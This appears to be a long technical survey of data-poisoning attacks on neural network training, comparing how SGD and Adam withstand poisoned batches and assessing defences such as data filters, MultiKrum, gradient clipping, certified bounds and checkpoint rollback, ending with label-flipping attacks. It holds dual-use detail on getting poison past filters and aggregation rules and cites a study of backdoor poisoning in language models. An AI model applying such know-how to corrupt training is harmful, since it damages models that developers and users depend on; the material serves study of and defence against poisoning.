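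Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for thousands of steps, so Adam moves the weight by one learning rate per step, and then a poisoned batch produces a gradient of 10. Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square become $m = 1.009$ and $v = 0.1001$, and the weight moves by $1.009/0.316 \approx 3.2$ learning rates. SGD would have moved the weight 1,000 times as far as in an ordinary step.

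*Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, gives the limit on a step as $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2} \approx 3.16$ learning rates for a weight whose earlier gradients were all zero. An attacker can more than double this by making the gradient grow by 11 per cent at every step. The steps then approach 7.3 learning rates, because $m$ keeps up with the growth better than $v$ does. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives a looser general limit of 10, which falls to 1.41 with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common setting for language models.

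A spike's total effect is also larger than a single step shows, because its contribution to $m$ decays slowly. In the example, the weight keeps drifting for a few dozen steps and moves about 32 learning rates in total, which is still far less than a thousand.

### How poison could slow Adam down

The spike leaves $v$ inflated for much longer. After a hundred steps, the clean gradient of 0.01 moves the weight by only 3 per cent of the usual distance, and after a thousand steps by 5 per cent. Recovering to 71 per cent takes about 6,900 steps, or about 17 epochs of 400 steps each. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the same recovery takes about 210 steps.

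Gradient spikes also occur without an attacker. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, found spikes up to a thousand times the typical size in language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. In their simulation of Adam, $m$ recovered from a spike in about 50 steps, while $v$ was still inflated after 200. Setting the spiked gradients to zero improved the final 60-million-weight model, so the spikes had done lasting harm.

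An attacker who poisons every batch can slow Adam without causing spikes. Suppose the honest gradient of a weight is 1 at every step and the poison adds either 3 or −3 at random. The average gradient is still 1, so SGD makes the same progress on average. Under Adam, $\sqrt v$ rises to $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.16$, and progress falls to about a third of what it would be without poison. The search for poison tends to favour sideways gradients at low poison fractions, and these could therefore slow Adam even where they hardly slow SGD.

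This is a possible but untested explanation of the slow-down. Bouaziz and colleagues report no measurements of $v$. Their plots also show gradient ascent slowing the convolutional network's training under SGD, which has no second average to inflate, so some of the slow-down must have another cause. One test would be to raise Adam's learning rate in proportion to the growth of $\sqrt v$ and see whether this restores the lost speed.

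### The convolutional network under Adam

The following figures are the best validation accuracy the network reached, with the epoch in brackets:

| Poisoned fraction | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
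| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

Little is Enough had made most runs diverge under SGD, but here, at 1 per cent, it lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Differences of a tenth of a point mean little in these results, since gradient ascent appears to do less damage at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent.

With a fifth of each batch poisoned by gradient ascent, the network reaches its best result at epoch 34 instead of epoch 4, and that result is 5.9 points worse. The epoch of the best result is an imperfect measure of training speed. Without poison, the network doesn't improve in the 46 epochs after its peak, probably because it has started to memorise the training pictures, and poison may delay this memorising as well as the learning. The number of epochs needed to reach a fixed accuracy, say 60 per cent, would measure the slow-down more directly.

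### Does Adam protect the learner?

Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the failure to Adam's normalisation. This is plausible, but normalisation alone does not prevent poisoning. False gradients sent directly reduced the same network to random guessing under Adam, even at 1 per cent. The samples failed because their gradients did not match the false gradients closely enough.

Under SGD, a poison gradient that poorly imitates the one the attacker wants can still do damage if it is large. Suppose two weights both have honest gradients of 1, and the poison contributes −50 to the first and nothing to the second. The combined gradient is roughly $(-49,\ 1)$, and SGD takes a huge step uphill. If these gradients persist, Adam moves both weights by one learning rate per step, the first in the wrong direction and the second in the right one, so to a first approximation the loss doesn't change. To drive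 Adam uphill, the attacker has to reverse the gradients of many weights at once, so a very large gradient concentrated in a few of them is mostly wasted. An attacker who sends gradients directly can reverse the gradients of all 1.6 million weights with one vector, but the gradients of a few pictures are unlikely to have the right sign for so many weights.

The attack was also not designed for Adam. None of the three search objectives accounts for Adam's rescaling, even though the attacker knows which optimiser the learner uses. A cosine mostly reflects the weights with the largest gradients, but Adam moves weights with small gradients about as far as those with large ones. An attacker could search for samples that make Adam's update point in a direction that increases the loss, estimating $m$ and $v$ from the auxiliary data and the poison already submitted. Until someone tries this, the table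 shows only that Adam withstands poison designed for a different update rule.

In attacks with other goals, Adam has no consistent advantage. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) re-examined two attacks that make a network misclassify a chosen picture. These had originally been tested only on networks pre-trained with Adam, and networks trained with SGD were significantly harder to poison. *BackWeak* (2025) planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that SGD was generally better for the attacker on CIFAR-10 and Adam on the harder ImageNet-50, but the choice of optimiser had a minor effect overall. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) trained networks on pictures poisoned in advance, using nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Mean accuracy was 12.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Attacks like these teach the network a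 false pattern, which it will learn with any competent optimiser. The optimiser should matter most where the attack depends on step length.

### The vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information across patches in attention layers. Bouaziz and colleagues attacked ViT-tiny, which divides a CIFAR-10 picture into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. They trained it with Adam-type updates because practitioners nearly always train vision transformers that way.

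Gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient reduced the network trained with Adam to guessing once the poisoned fraction was high enough. Little is Enough only slowed its training. Bouaziz and colleagues say the attacks were less successful overall than on the convolutional network and needed more poison. Still, Adam is not a sufficient defence, since the two attacks that succeeded were not designed for it.

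On the transformer, the attacks rank in the reverse of their order on the convolutional network under SGD. Part of this reversal already appears in the table above, where the convolutional network is trained with Adam. At 10 per cent, gradient ascent does the most damage and Little is Enough the least. At 20 per cent, gradient ascent is still the most damaging and the other two are close. So the change of optimiser probably explains much of why Little is Enough is no longer the most damaging attack, while something about the transformer or how it was trained allowed the other two attacks to ruin training instead of only slowing it.

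Normalisation layers may be why the transformer needed more poison. The convolutional network has none, so a picture that produces very long features also produces a long gradient. In a standard ViT-tiny, a layer just before the output layer rescales the 192 features to a length of about $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$, apart from a learned adjustment. The bound derived earlier then limits any picture's gradient in the output layer to a length of $\sqrt2 \times 13.9 \approx 19.6$. The attacker can therefore cancel an honest mean gradient there of length at most 0.2 with 1 per cent of the batch, 4.9 with 20 per cent and 18.1 with 48 per cent. A crafted picture also has little advantage in the output layer over an ordinary picture with the wrong label.

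This calculation covers a single layer, and normalisation doesn't limit gradients everywhere. Huang and colleagues found gradient spikes especially often in the normalisation layers of their language models. Transformers may also be easier to poison in one respect, because they normally use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and a search that differentiates twice works better on smooth functions.

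### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

Comparing the convolutional network under SGD with the transformer under Adam can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture. Comparing the two networks under Adam holds the optimiser fixed, but they differ in size, activation function and normalisation as well as in attention. The cleanest comparison is between SGD and Adam on the convolutional network. Even there, Adam both averages gradients over time and rescales them, while SGD does neither, and each optimiser ran at only one learning rate.

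The transformer has not been tested with SGD. Running both networks with both optimisers, all three attacks and several learning rates would show whether Little is Enough depends on SGD and whether gradient ascent depends on the transformer. Adding normalisation layers to the convolutional network would test the explanation above, and using SGD with momentum would separate the effects of averaging and rescaling.

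Starting the optimisers from the same partly trained network would also help, because an optimiser that learns badly without an attack will look bad under attack too. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) shows how much this matters. Muon is a recent optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the running average of its gradients so that no direction in the matrix dominates the step. The experiments trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of which sent false gradients, and a server that combined the gradients with a robust rule instead of averaging them.

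When Malinovsky and colleagues trained a residual network under their adaptive attack, Muon reached 74.0 per cent accuracy and the next best method, which uses only the sign of each gradient, reached 41.3. But Muon was already far ahead of some of its rivals without an attack. On honest data it reached 88.6 per cent, while a simpler method that scales each layer's update to a fixed length reached 50.8. Malinovsky and colleagues then started both of these methods from the same trained network and continued for 200 rounds. The gap without an attack was now 0.6 points. Under two attacks, Muon lost 0.8 and 1.9 points less than the simpler method, and only the larger difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

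They also tested AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, on a ViT-tiny. Without an attack, AdamW and Muon reached similar accuracy, 64.7 and 66.5 per cent. When five of the 25 messages were reversed and amplified gradients, AdamW fell to 21.5 per cent and Muon to 31.7, even with the robust rule in place. This is further evidence against relying on an Adam-type optimiser for safety, although all these attackers sent gradients directly and did not have to find images that would produce them.

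### Momentum, learning rate and batch size

Momentum, the averaging of gradients over time, helps a server resist poisoning if each worker applies it before sending its message. With a weight of 0.1 on the newest gradient, the random part of an honest message eventually shrinks to about 23 per cent of its original size, which makes false messages easier to distinguish. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) combines momentum with a fixed step length and a robust rule for combining the workers' messages, and reports stable training across a range of attacks on digit recognition and small language models.

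A learner that draws anonymous samples can only average whole batches over time, including any poison in them. This averaging cancels random errors in the poison but preserves a consistent push in one direction.

Lowering the learning rate can stop SGD from diverging, as in the one-weight model. Under Adam, a lower rate slows the attacker, who can still move the weights a long way given enough steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that moves by 0.001 in the same direction at each of 20,000 steps travels 20 units, far more than a typical weight's initial size.

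The effect of batch size depends on whether the attacker sends gradients or samples. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with eight workers, three of which sent malicious gradients using the Little is Enough attack. When the server took the median of each gradient coordinate, accuracy rose from 33.1 per cent with 32 samples per worker per step to 83.3 per cent with 512. Without an attack, the larger batches lowered accuracy from 92.3 to 87.3 per cent, because total computation was fixed and the network therefore took fewer steps.

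Large batches help in that setting because each message is an average over its batch. With sixteen times as many samples, honest messages vary a quarter as much. Little is Enough scales its bias to that variation, so the bias shrinks too. Yang and colleagues also fixed the length of the server's step, which raised accuracy with the smaller batches from 33.1 to 61.3 per cent. Fixing the step length made no difference against reversed gradients when the server used Krum, a rule that keeps only the message closest to its neighbours. Accuracy was 10 per cent at every batch size either way.

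Larger batches give a poisoner who submits individual samples more pictures to adjust at the same poisoned fraction, and the variation between single samples doesn't shrink as the batch grows. At 1 per cent, the attacker can adjust one picture in a batch of 100 but 50 in a batch of 5,000, which should allow a closer match to the false gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so how much this helps is unknown.

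Backdoor attacks can need more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contains more of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued the training of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. They poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the samples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. The total number of poisoned samples mattered most, but the attack needed more of them at higher densities. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data, however much poison each batch contains. Adam's limit on step length would produce this pattern, since five times as much poison in one batch doesn't move the weights five times as far.

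## Which defences work against poisoned batches?

Besides choosing the optimiser and the batch size, a developer can discard suspicious samples, combine gradients by a rule that resists outliers, limit the influence of each sample, or return to an earlier version of the model. Several of these defences make the attack harder, but none reliably stops an attacker who plans for it. Only MultiKrum, a rule for combining gradients, and returning to an earlier version have been tested against samples crafted at every training step. The evidence for the others comes from tests on simpler models or against less capable attackers.

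### Filtering the data

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies two filters for linear classifiers with two classes. The sphere filter discards samples too far from the average of their class. The slab filter also discards distant samples, but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

A sphere leaves the attacker a lot of room when samples have many features. If 3,072 features each vary by about 1, an ordinary sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from its class average, so the sphere needs at least that radius. The attacker can then move a sample by 55 in a single direction, where honest samples vary by only about 1. The slab filter blocks this only in the direction that separates the classes.

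For filters like these, Steinhardt and colleagues can limit the damage from every possible attack at once. The learner chooses the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the poison that gets through. That minimum can't be higher than the total loss at any other weights, so for every $\theta$,

$$\text{clean loss after the attack} \;\le\; \frac1n L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(\theta; x, y) .$$

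$D_c$ is the set of $n$ clean samples, $L$ is the sum of their losses, $\ell$ is the loss of one sample, $\mathcal F$ is the set of samples that pass the filter, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned samples divided by $n$. If some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and no sample in $\mathcal F$ has a loss above 2 at that $\theta$, poisoning with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ can't push the average clean loss above 0.11. Without a filter, the loss of a poisoned sample has no upper limit, so the damage is unlimited too.

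To find a good $\theta$, their algorithm repeatedly picks the permitted sample with the highest loss and updates the model on it. The samples it collects also form an attack that often comes close to the bound. Bouaziz and colleagues cite this algorithm as a precedent for an attacker who intervenes at every step.

A filter that used the true class averages worked well on two image tasks. With 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4 per cent. The error was guaranteed not to exceed 7 per cent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10 per cent for telling dogs from fish. On IMDB film reviews, though, 3 poisoned samples per 100 raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant features in the reviews, which give an attacker more ways to get past the filter.

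In practice, a developer has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks with up to 5 poisoned samples per 100. With 30 per 100, the attacker shifted the averages, and the error on the digits rose to 40 per cent.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of every class:

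| Filter | What it discards | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Samples far from their class average | Search only among samples inside the limit |
| Slab | Samples far from their class average along the line between classes | Search only among samples inside the limit |
| Loss | Samples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Cluster the poison, so that the model learns to fit it |
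| Main directions (SVD) | Samples that differ from the data's main patterns of variation | Cluster the poison, so that it becomes one of the patterns |
| Nearest neighbours | Samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Submit at least six near-copies |

With 3 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, these attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3 to 24 per cent, and the error on IMDB from 12 to 29 per cent. Clustering the poisoned samples does little to weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that for two common linear classifiers, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned samples can also produce it with copies of just two, one per class, provided the set of permitted samples for each class is convex. Removing duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. Stronger regularisation,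 which penalises large weights, can make the attack more effective, because the model then fits the few poisoned samples less closely and the attacker can use more extreme ones.

These attackers act only once, but they know the clean training data and the test data, which Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker does not. An attacker who adds one sample to each batch of 100 also can't form a cluster within a batch. Filtering each batch separately would prevent clustering when the poisoned fraction is this low, but with ten classes, a batch of 100 has only about ten samples of each, too few to establish what is normal. If the filter pools many batches, the attacker can build up a cluster over time.

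Bouaziz and colleagues did not test any filter of this kind. But a filter narrows the feasible set, and their attack weakened when they restricted that set. A sphere filter on pixels might block few poisoned pictures, even ones that a person would reject at once. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and uniform random noise has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a picture of pure noise lies only about a fifth farther from a class average than a typical photograph does. Checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar values would expose the noise much more easily.

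Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks, because it assumes that the learner finds the weights with the lowest possible loss. A filter might still protect a deep network, but the developer would have to test whether it does.

### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation rules target outliers among the gradients instead of the samples. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle gradient value in the batch for each weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If nine gradients have values between 0.1 and 0.3 for some weight and the tenth has −100, the average is about −9.8, while the median and a mean trimmed by one value at each end stay between 0.1 and 0.3.

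Both rules suit workers who each send an average over many samples. When a developer applies them to single samples, they can remove what the network needs to learn. In the output layer analysed earlier, only samples labelled "cat" can raise the weights of the cat score, and these samples make up a tenth of a balanced ten-class batch. The others lower the weights or leave them unchanged, so the median can never raise any of them. A mean trimmed by a tenth at each end discards nearly all the cat samples. The developer can first average small groups of samples and then take the median of the group averages, but one poisoned sample contaminates its whole group. If a batch is split into ten groups of ten, five poisoned samples can contaminate half the groups.

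MultiKrum avoids this problem by keeping or discarding whole gradients. It gives each gradient $v_i$ a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{i\to j} \lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the $n(1-f)-2$ gradients closest to $v_i$. Here $n$ is the number of gradients, and $f$ is the tolerance, the largest share of malicious gradients the rule should withstand. MultiKrum then averages the $n(1-f)-2$ gradients with the lowest scores. For 100 gradients and a tolerance of 0.1, it keeps 88 and discards 12. If five are malicious and MultiKrum discards all of them, it also discards seven honest ones. If all five pass, their share of the average rises slightly, from 5 to 5.7 per cent.

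Little is Enough passes because honest gradients vary so much. If $V = \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ is their total variance, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about $2V$, because both deviate from the mean. The false gradient $g - z\sigma$ is at a squared distance of only about $(1+z^2)V$ from an honest one, and at distance zero from its own copies. In a batch of 100 with five copies, each copy has a score of about $84(1+z^2)V$, compared with $176V$ for a typical honest gradient. The false gradients therefore look more normal than the honest ones up to $z \approx 1.05$. At that value they shift the average by 0.06 standard deviations in every coordinate, which is small compared with the variation between samples but may be large compared with the mean gradient.

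Gradient ascent is harder to hide. When 5 per cent of the batch is poisoned, it needs a vector of at least $-19g$, whose squared distance from an honest gradient is about $V + 400\lVert g\rVert^2$. That vector is hard to tell from an honest gradient only when the honest mean is shorter than about a twentieth of $\lVert\sigma\rVert$.

The following results are for SGD and MultiKrum with a tolerance of 0.1. The accuracy rows give the best validation accuracy when Bouaziz and colleagues sent the false gradients directly. The other rows give the average share of crafted samples that MultiKrum kept when they poisoned the data instead.

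| Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent: accuracy under false gradients | 65.1% | 63.2% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| Gradient ascent: crafted samples kept | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient: accuracy under false gradients | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| Orthogonal gradient: crafted samples kept | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| Little is Enough: accuracy under false gradients | 41.7% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
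| Little is Enough: crafted samples kept | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

Against Little is Enough, MultiKrum does no better than a rule that discards 12 of 100 gradients at random, which would keep 88 per cent of the poison on average. When 20 per cent of the batch is poisoned, MultiKrum does no better than chance against any of the three attacks, because the poison exceeds its tolerance. It discards only 12 gradients from a batch of 100, so at least eight of the 20 poisoned samples would pass even if every discarded gradient were poisoned.

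With 5 per cent poison, the Little is Enough samples drastically reduced the network's accuracy, but Bouaziz and colleagues observe that an attack can fail even when MultiKrum selects its samples at a high rate. They find that MultiKrum makes the network more robust overall but slightly less accurate.

One reason is that a sample can pass because the attacker's search failed. If the search produces a picture whose gradient resembles an honest one, MultiKrum will probably keep it, and it will do no harm. A gradient that passes also can't be much longer than its neighbours, which rules out the very long steps that may have made training diverge under plain averaging. The attacker has to push training slightly in the same direction at every step instead, and a picture can only partly reproduce that push. The selection rates are also averages over all epochs, including steps after a network had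 collapsed, when passing no longer made a difference.

In distributed training, the gradients arrive separately, so MultiKrum only has to compare them. Ordinary centralised training adds the gradients up as it computes them, so it never stores them separately. For the network with 1.6 million weights, storing 100 gradients takes about 640 megabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing all 4,950 pairs takes about 8 billion multiplications per step, which is by a rough count several times the work of the training step. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 100 gradients would take up 1.4 terabytes even at two bytes per number. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, so a developer of a large model would probably have to compare group averages or only some of the layers.

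### Clipping and noise

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$ to exactly $C$ and leaves its direction unchanged. If the learner clips each sample's gradient before averaging, one sample in 100 can contribute at most $C/100$ to the update, however extreme it is. An attacker with a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch can contribute at most $\alpha C$. To halt training, this must match the honest contribution, so the mean of the clipped honest gradients can be no longer than

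$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,C ,$$

which is about $0.01\,C$ at 1 per cent and $0.11\,C$ at 10 per cent. The honest mean may fall this low late in training, but by then the network has already learned most of its task.

Many developers clip only the batch's average gradient, which gives much weaker protection than clipping each sample's gradient. Suppose the honest samples contribute a gradient of length 1 and the poison contributes one of length 10 in the opposite direction. Their sum has length 9 and points in the poison's direction. Clipping it to length 1 makes the step smaller, but the step still tends to increase the loss on the honest samples.

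Clipping each sample's gradient should work well against an attack that relies on very long gradients, as Little is Enough may have done under SGD, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not try it. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) reported an early test of clipping against other poisoning attacks. They had noticed that poisoned samples' gradients tend to be longer than those of clean samples and to point in different directions, so they trained with DP-SGD, a method from privacy research that clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise.

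In one experiment, a linear model learned to tell dresses from coats with up to 40 poisoned samples added per 100 clean ones. When the attacker flipped labels at random, the model lost 2.8 per cent of its accuracy, and clipping the gradients cut this to 1.1 per cent. Clipping did not help against the attack generated by Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm. The model lost 17.8 per cent of its accuracy without clipping and 21.7 per cent at one of the stricter clipping settings. This attack's 4,320 poisoned samples included 3,970 copies of a single coat. Clipping limits the length of each gradient, but thousands of gradients pointing the same way still add up. Adding noise did not help against either attack.

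Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen input. On a set of shopping records, clipping and a little noise cut the success rate of a single poisoned sample from 47 to 9 per cent. When the attacker could use several samples, clipping alone left the success rate above 94 per cent, although the average number needed rose from about one to more than five. Hong and colleagues explain that several poisoned samples in the same batch make up for the limit that clipping puts on each one. Enough noise stopped most of these attacks, but the linear model lost 75 per cent of its accuracy.

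Noise harms training so much because it affects every weight. DP-SGD adds to each entry of the summed gradient a random number with standard deviation $kC$, where $k$ is the noise multiplier. With 1.6 million weights, 100 samples and $k = 1$, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about $12.6\,C$, more than a thousand times the most that one poisoned sample can contribute. Over many steps the noise partly cancels, which weakens its protection, while the contributions of a poisoner who pushes in a constant direction add up.

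### Provable limits on training

Filters, robust rules and clipping don't establish how much harm an unknown attack could do. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calculates a limit on that harm for a particular network and training run. Alongside ordinary training, its method tracks a lower and an upper bound that each weight must stay between, whatever the attacker does.

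The two limits start out equal. At each step, the method works out the smallest and largest gradient each weight could receive, given every set of weights the attacker might already have caused and the worst samples they could add now. It then uses these gradients to update the limits. After training, the method certifies a prediction if the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score.

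Suppose clipping keeps each sample's gradient for some weight between −1 and 1, and the attacker may replace one sample in a batch of 100. The average gradient can then change by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is uncertain by 0.002 in either direction after the first step. Over 20,000 steps, this adds up to an uncertainty of at least 40, which is far too much to certify anything. The uncertainty grows faster than this sum because uncertain weights make later gradients uncertain too. The method therefore works best with large batches and few steps.

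Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who closely matches the one in this threat model. The attacker knows the weights, the data and the order of the batches, and may poison a fixed number of samples in *every* batch. If the attacker may add arbitrary samples, the developer has to clip gradients, since nothing else limits the influence of those samples. Training can proceed as usual if the attacker may only change samples by a limited amount. Calculating the limits on the attacker's influence typically takes less time than the training itself.

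The most relevant test uses retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network without scans from the rarest class of disease, then added that class by training only the fully connected layer, in batches of 6,000. They assumed that up to 600 samples per batch, or 10 per cent, were poisoned. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network at about 600 poisoned samples per batch. Below that number, the developer could be sure that the extra training had not made the network worse. When the attacker could instead make slight changes to pixels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the same level at about 500 samples. The guarantee was weaker still when the attacker could choose both pictures and labels.

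These fractions cover much of the range in which Bouaziz and colleagues' attack worked, but the task is far easier to certify because it has two classes, the convolutional layers stay fixed, and the researchers assume that the original training data were clean. The limits loosen with every added layer and are especially loose for the usual loss with more than two classes. The method also lets every weight take its worst value at once, which no real set of samples could produce. A failed certificate therefore does not mean that an attack exists. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) obtain tighter limits in *Abstract Gradient Training* with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can represent the on-off behaviour of ReLU units exactly.

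Deep Partition Aggregation gives stronger guarantees than the 2024 method in every setting that Sosnin and colleagues compared, all of them label-flipping attacks on MNIST. It divides the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, so a poisoned sample can influence only one vote. The version in the comparison needs 3,000 models, which take a lot of computation, and its guarantee depends on the *total* number of poisoned samples. An attacker who adds a new image to each of 20,000 batches could influence all 3,000 models.

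### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who regularly saves the network's weights can discard a ruined network and return to an earlier saved version, called a checkpoint. Early stopping is a similar defence that ends training when accuracy on validation data stops improving.

Using the weights with the best validation accuracy, instead of the final ones, reduces the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Bouaziz and colleagues selected weights this way after each run and measured them on separate test data. At 1 per cent poisoning, the Little is Enough attack still degraded the network significantly. When they compared the three feasible sets, the best version of the network was less degraded than the final one.

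Returning to an earlier checkpoint recovers only what the network learned before the attack took effect. The direct gradient attacks on plain averaging left no good checkpoint, but with poisoned samples the network often learned something before it collapsed. An attacker who only slows training may cause no collapse, and the developer might blame the poor result on a badly chosen learning rate. Returning to a checkpoint also doesn't remove the attacker, who can ruin the network again as soon as training resumes.

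To choose a checkpoint, the developer needs validation data that the attacker doesn't control, though a little contamination is tolerable. If 1 per cent of the validation samples are malicious, they can change the measured accuracy by at most one percentage point, which can't hide a fall from 65 to 10 per cent. But if the attacker can write a large part of the validation set, the measured accuracy is a poor guide to the network's performance. Even clean validation data wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

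### A limit on robust aggregation

Better aggregation rules can't stop every poisoning attack. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a theorem by El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2023) that robust mean estimation is impossible below a certain threshold, which grows with the variety of the data and the size of the model.

Little is Enough gives a rough idea of why data variety and model size both matter. In its MultiKrum example, the attack could shift the average by 0.06 standard deviations in each coordinate without standing out. If every coordinate has standard deviation $s$ and the model has $d$ weights, the whole shift has length $0.06\,s\sqrt d$, which is about $76\,s$ for 1.6 million weights and $760\,s$ for a hundred times as many. More varied data also make the shift longer, by increasing $s$.

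A network can still learn from an inaccurate mean gradient. If the error is shorter than the honest mean, the combined gradient still points partly in the right direction, and a small enough step lowers the loss. The attacker also has to find samples that produce the error needed to prevent learning, which is harder than sending that error directly as a vector.

The theorem also does not rule out defences that use information beyond the submitted gradients. A developer with a small set of trusted samples can compute a gradient from them and reject submitted gradients that point in the opposite direction. A developer who knows where each sample came from can limit how many a single source contributes.

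Bouaziz and colleagues suspect that no defence against data poisoning can be impenetrable, and recommend combining several imperfect ones. A poisoned sample would then have to look like a real picture and have a gradient of ordinary length, close to the gradients of clean samples, while still pushing the network in a harmful direction. They did not test such a combination, so it is unclear how much it would weaken the attack.

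## What can an attacker do who may only relabel or reorder real data?

An attacker can put the wrong label on a real, unaltered photograph or choose when the network trains on it. Neither changes the photograph itself, so a filter that inspects pictures has no basis for rejecting it. This attacker acts during training, like the one Bouaziz and colleagues study, but can only use existing inputs.

### Choosing which labels to falsify

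*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the attacker control over the labels of a fraction $k$ of every batch. The attacker may falsify a fraction $b$ of those labels, so at most $kb$ of the batch is mislabelled. With 1,000 samples in a batch, $k = 0.2$ and $b = 0.25$, the attacker can choose among 200 samples and relabel 50. They can't alter pictures, add samples or send false gradients, but they see the current weights and the gradient of the clean batch, which is more than Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker knows. Such an attacker could be someone who has tampered with labelling software, an employee of a data supplier or a group of crowd workers, provided they can also see the model.

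The attack uses softmax regression, which is the output layer analysed earlier applied directly to the picture $x$. A sample with the label $y$ has the gradient $(q - e_y)\,x^\top$. A new label $c$ leaves $q$ and $x$ as they are and only replaces $e_y$ with $e_c$. Let $G$ be the honest mean gradient, with one row $G_c$ per class. In a batch of $N$ samples, the new label lowers the inner product of the batch gradient with $G$ by $(G_c\cdot x - G_y\cdot x)/N$. The most harmful label is therefore the class with the largest $G_c\cdot x$, and the attacker's gain from it is

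$$\Gamma = \max_c\, G_c\cdot x \;-\; G_y\cdot x .$$

The attacker computes $\Gamma$ for every picture they control and relabels those with the largest positive values until the budget runs out. An honest training step would change the score of class $c$ on a picture $x$ by $-\eta\, G_c\cdot x$, so the rule selects the pictures on which that step would most widen the gap between the correct class's score and some other class's score. The attacker then labels each selected picture with that other class.

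Take a batch of ten samples with three classes and two features, and suppose the rows of $G$ are $(-0.15,\ 0.05)$, $(0.05,\ -0.15)$ and $(0.1,\ 0.1)$. The attacker controls three of the samples:

| Sample | $x$ | Correct label | $G_1\cdot x$ | $G_2\cdot x$ | $G_3\cdot x$ | Most harmful label | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,\ 0)$ | 1 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.25 |
| B | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 2 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.23 |
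| C | $(0,\ 1)$ | 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.10 | None | 0 |

Without an attack, the inner product is $\lVert G\rVert^2 = 0.07$. An attacker who can flip only one label relabels A as class 3, which lowers the inner product to 0.045. Relabelling B as well lowers it to 0.022, which slows learning to about a third of its normal speed. The attacker does best to leave C alone, because relabelling it as class 2 would *raise* the inner product by 0.025 and help the learner. An attacker who flips labels at random will sometimes make this mistake.

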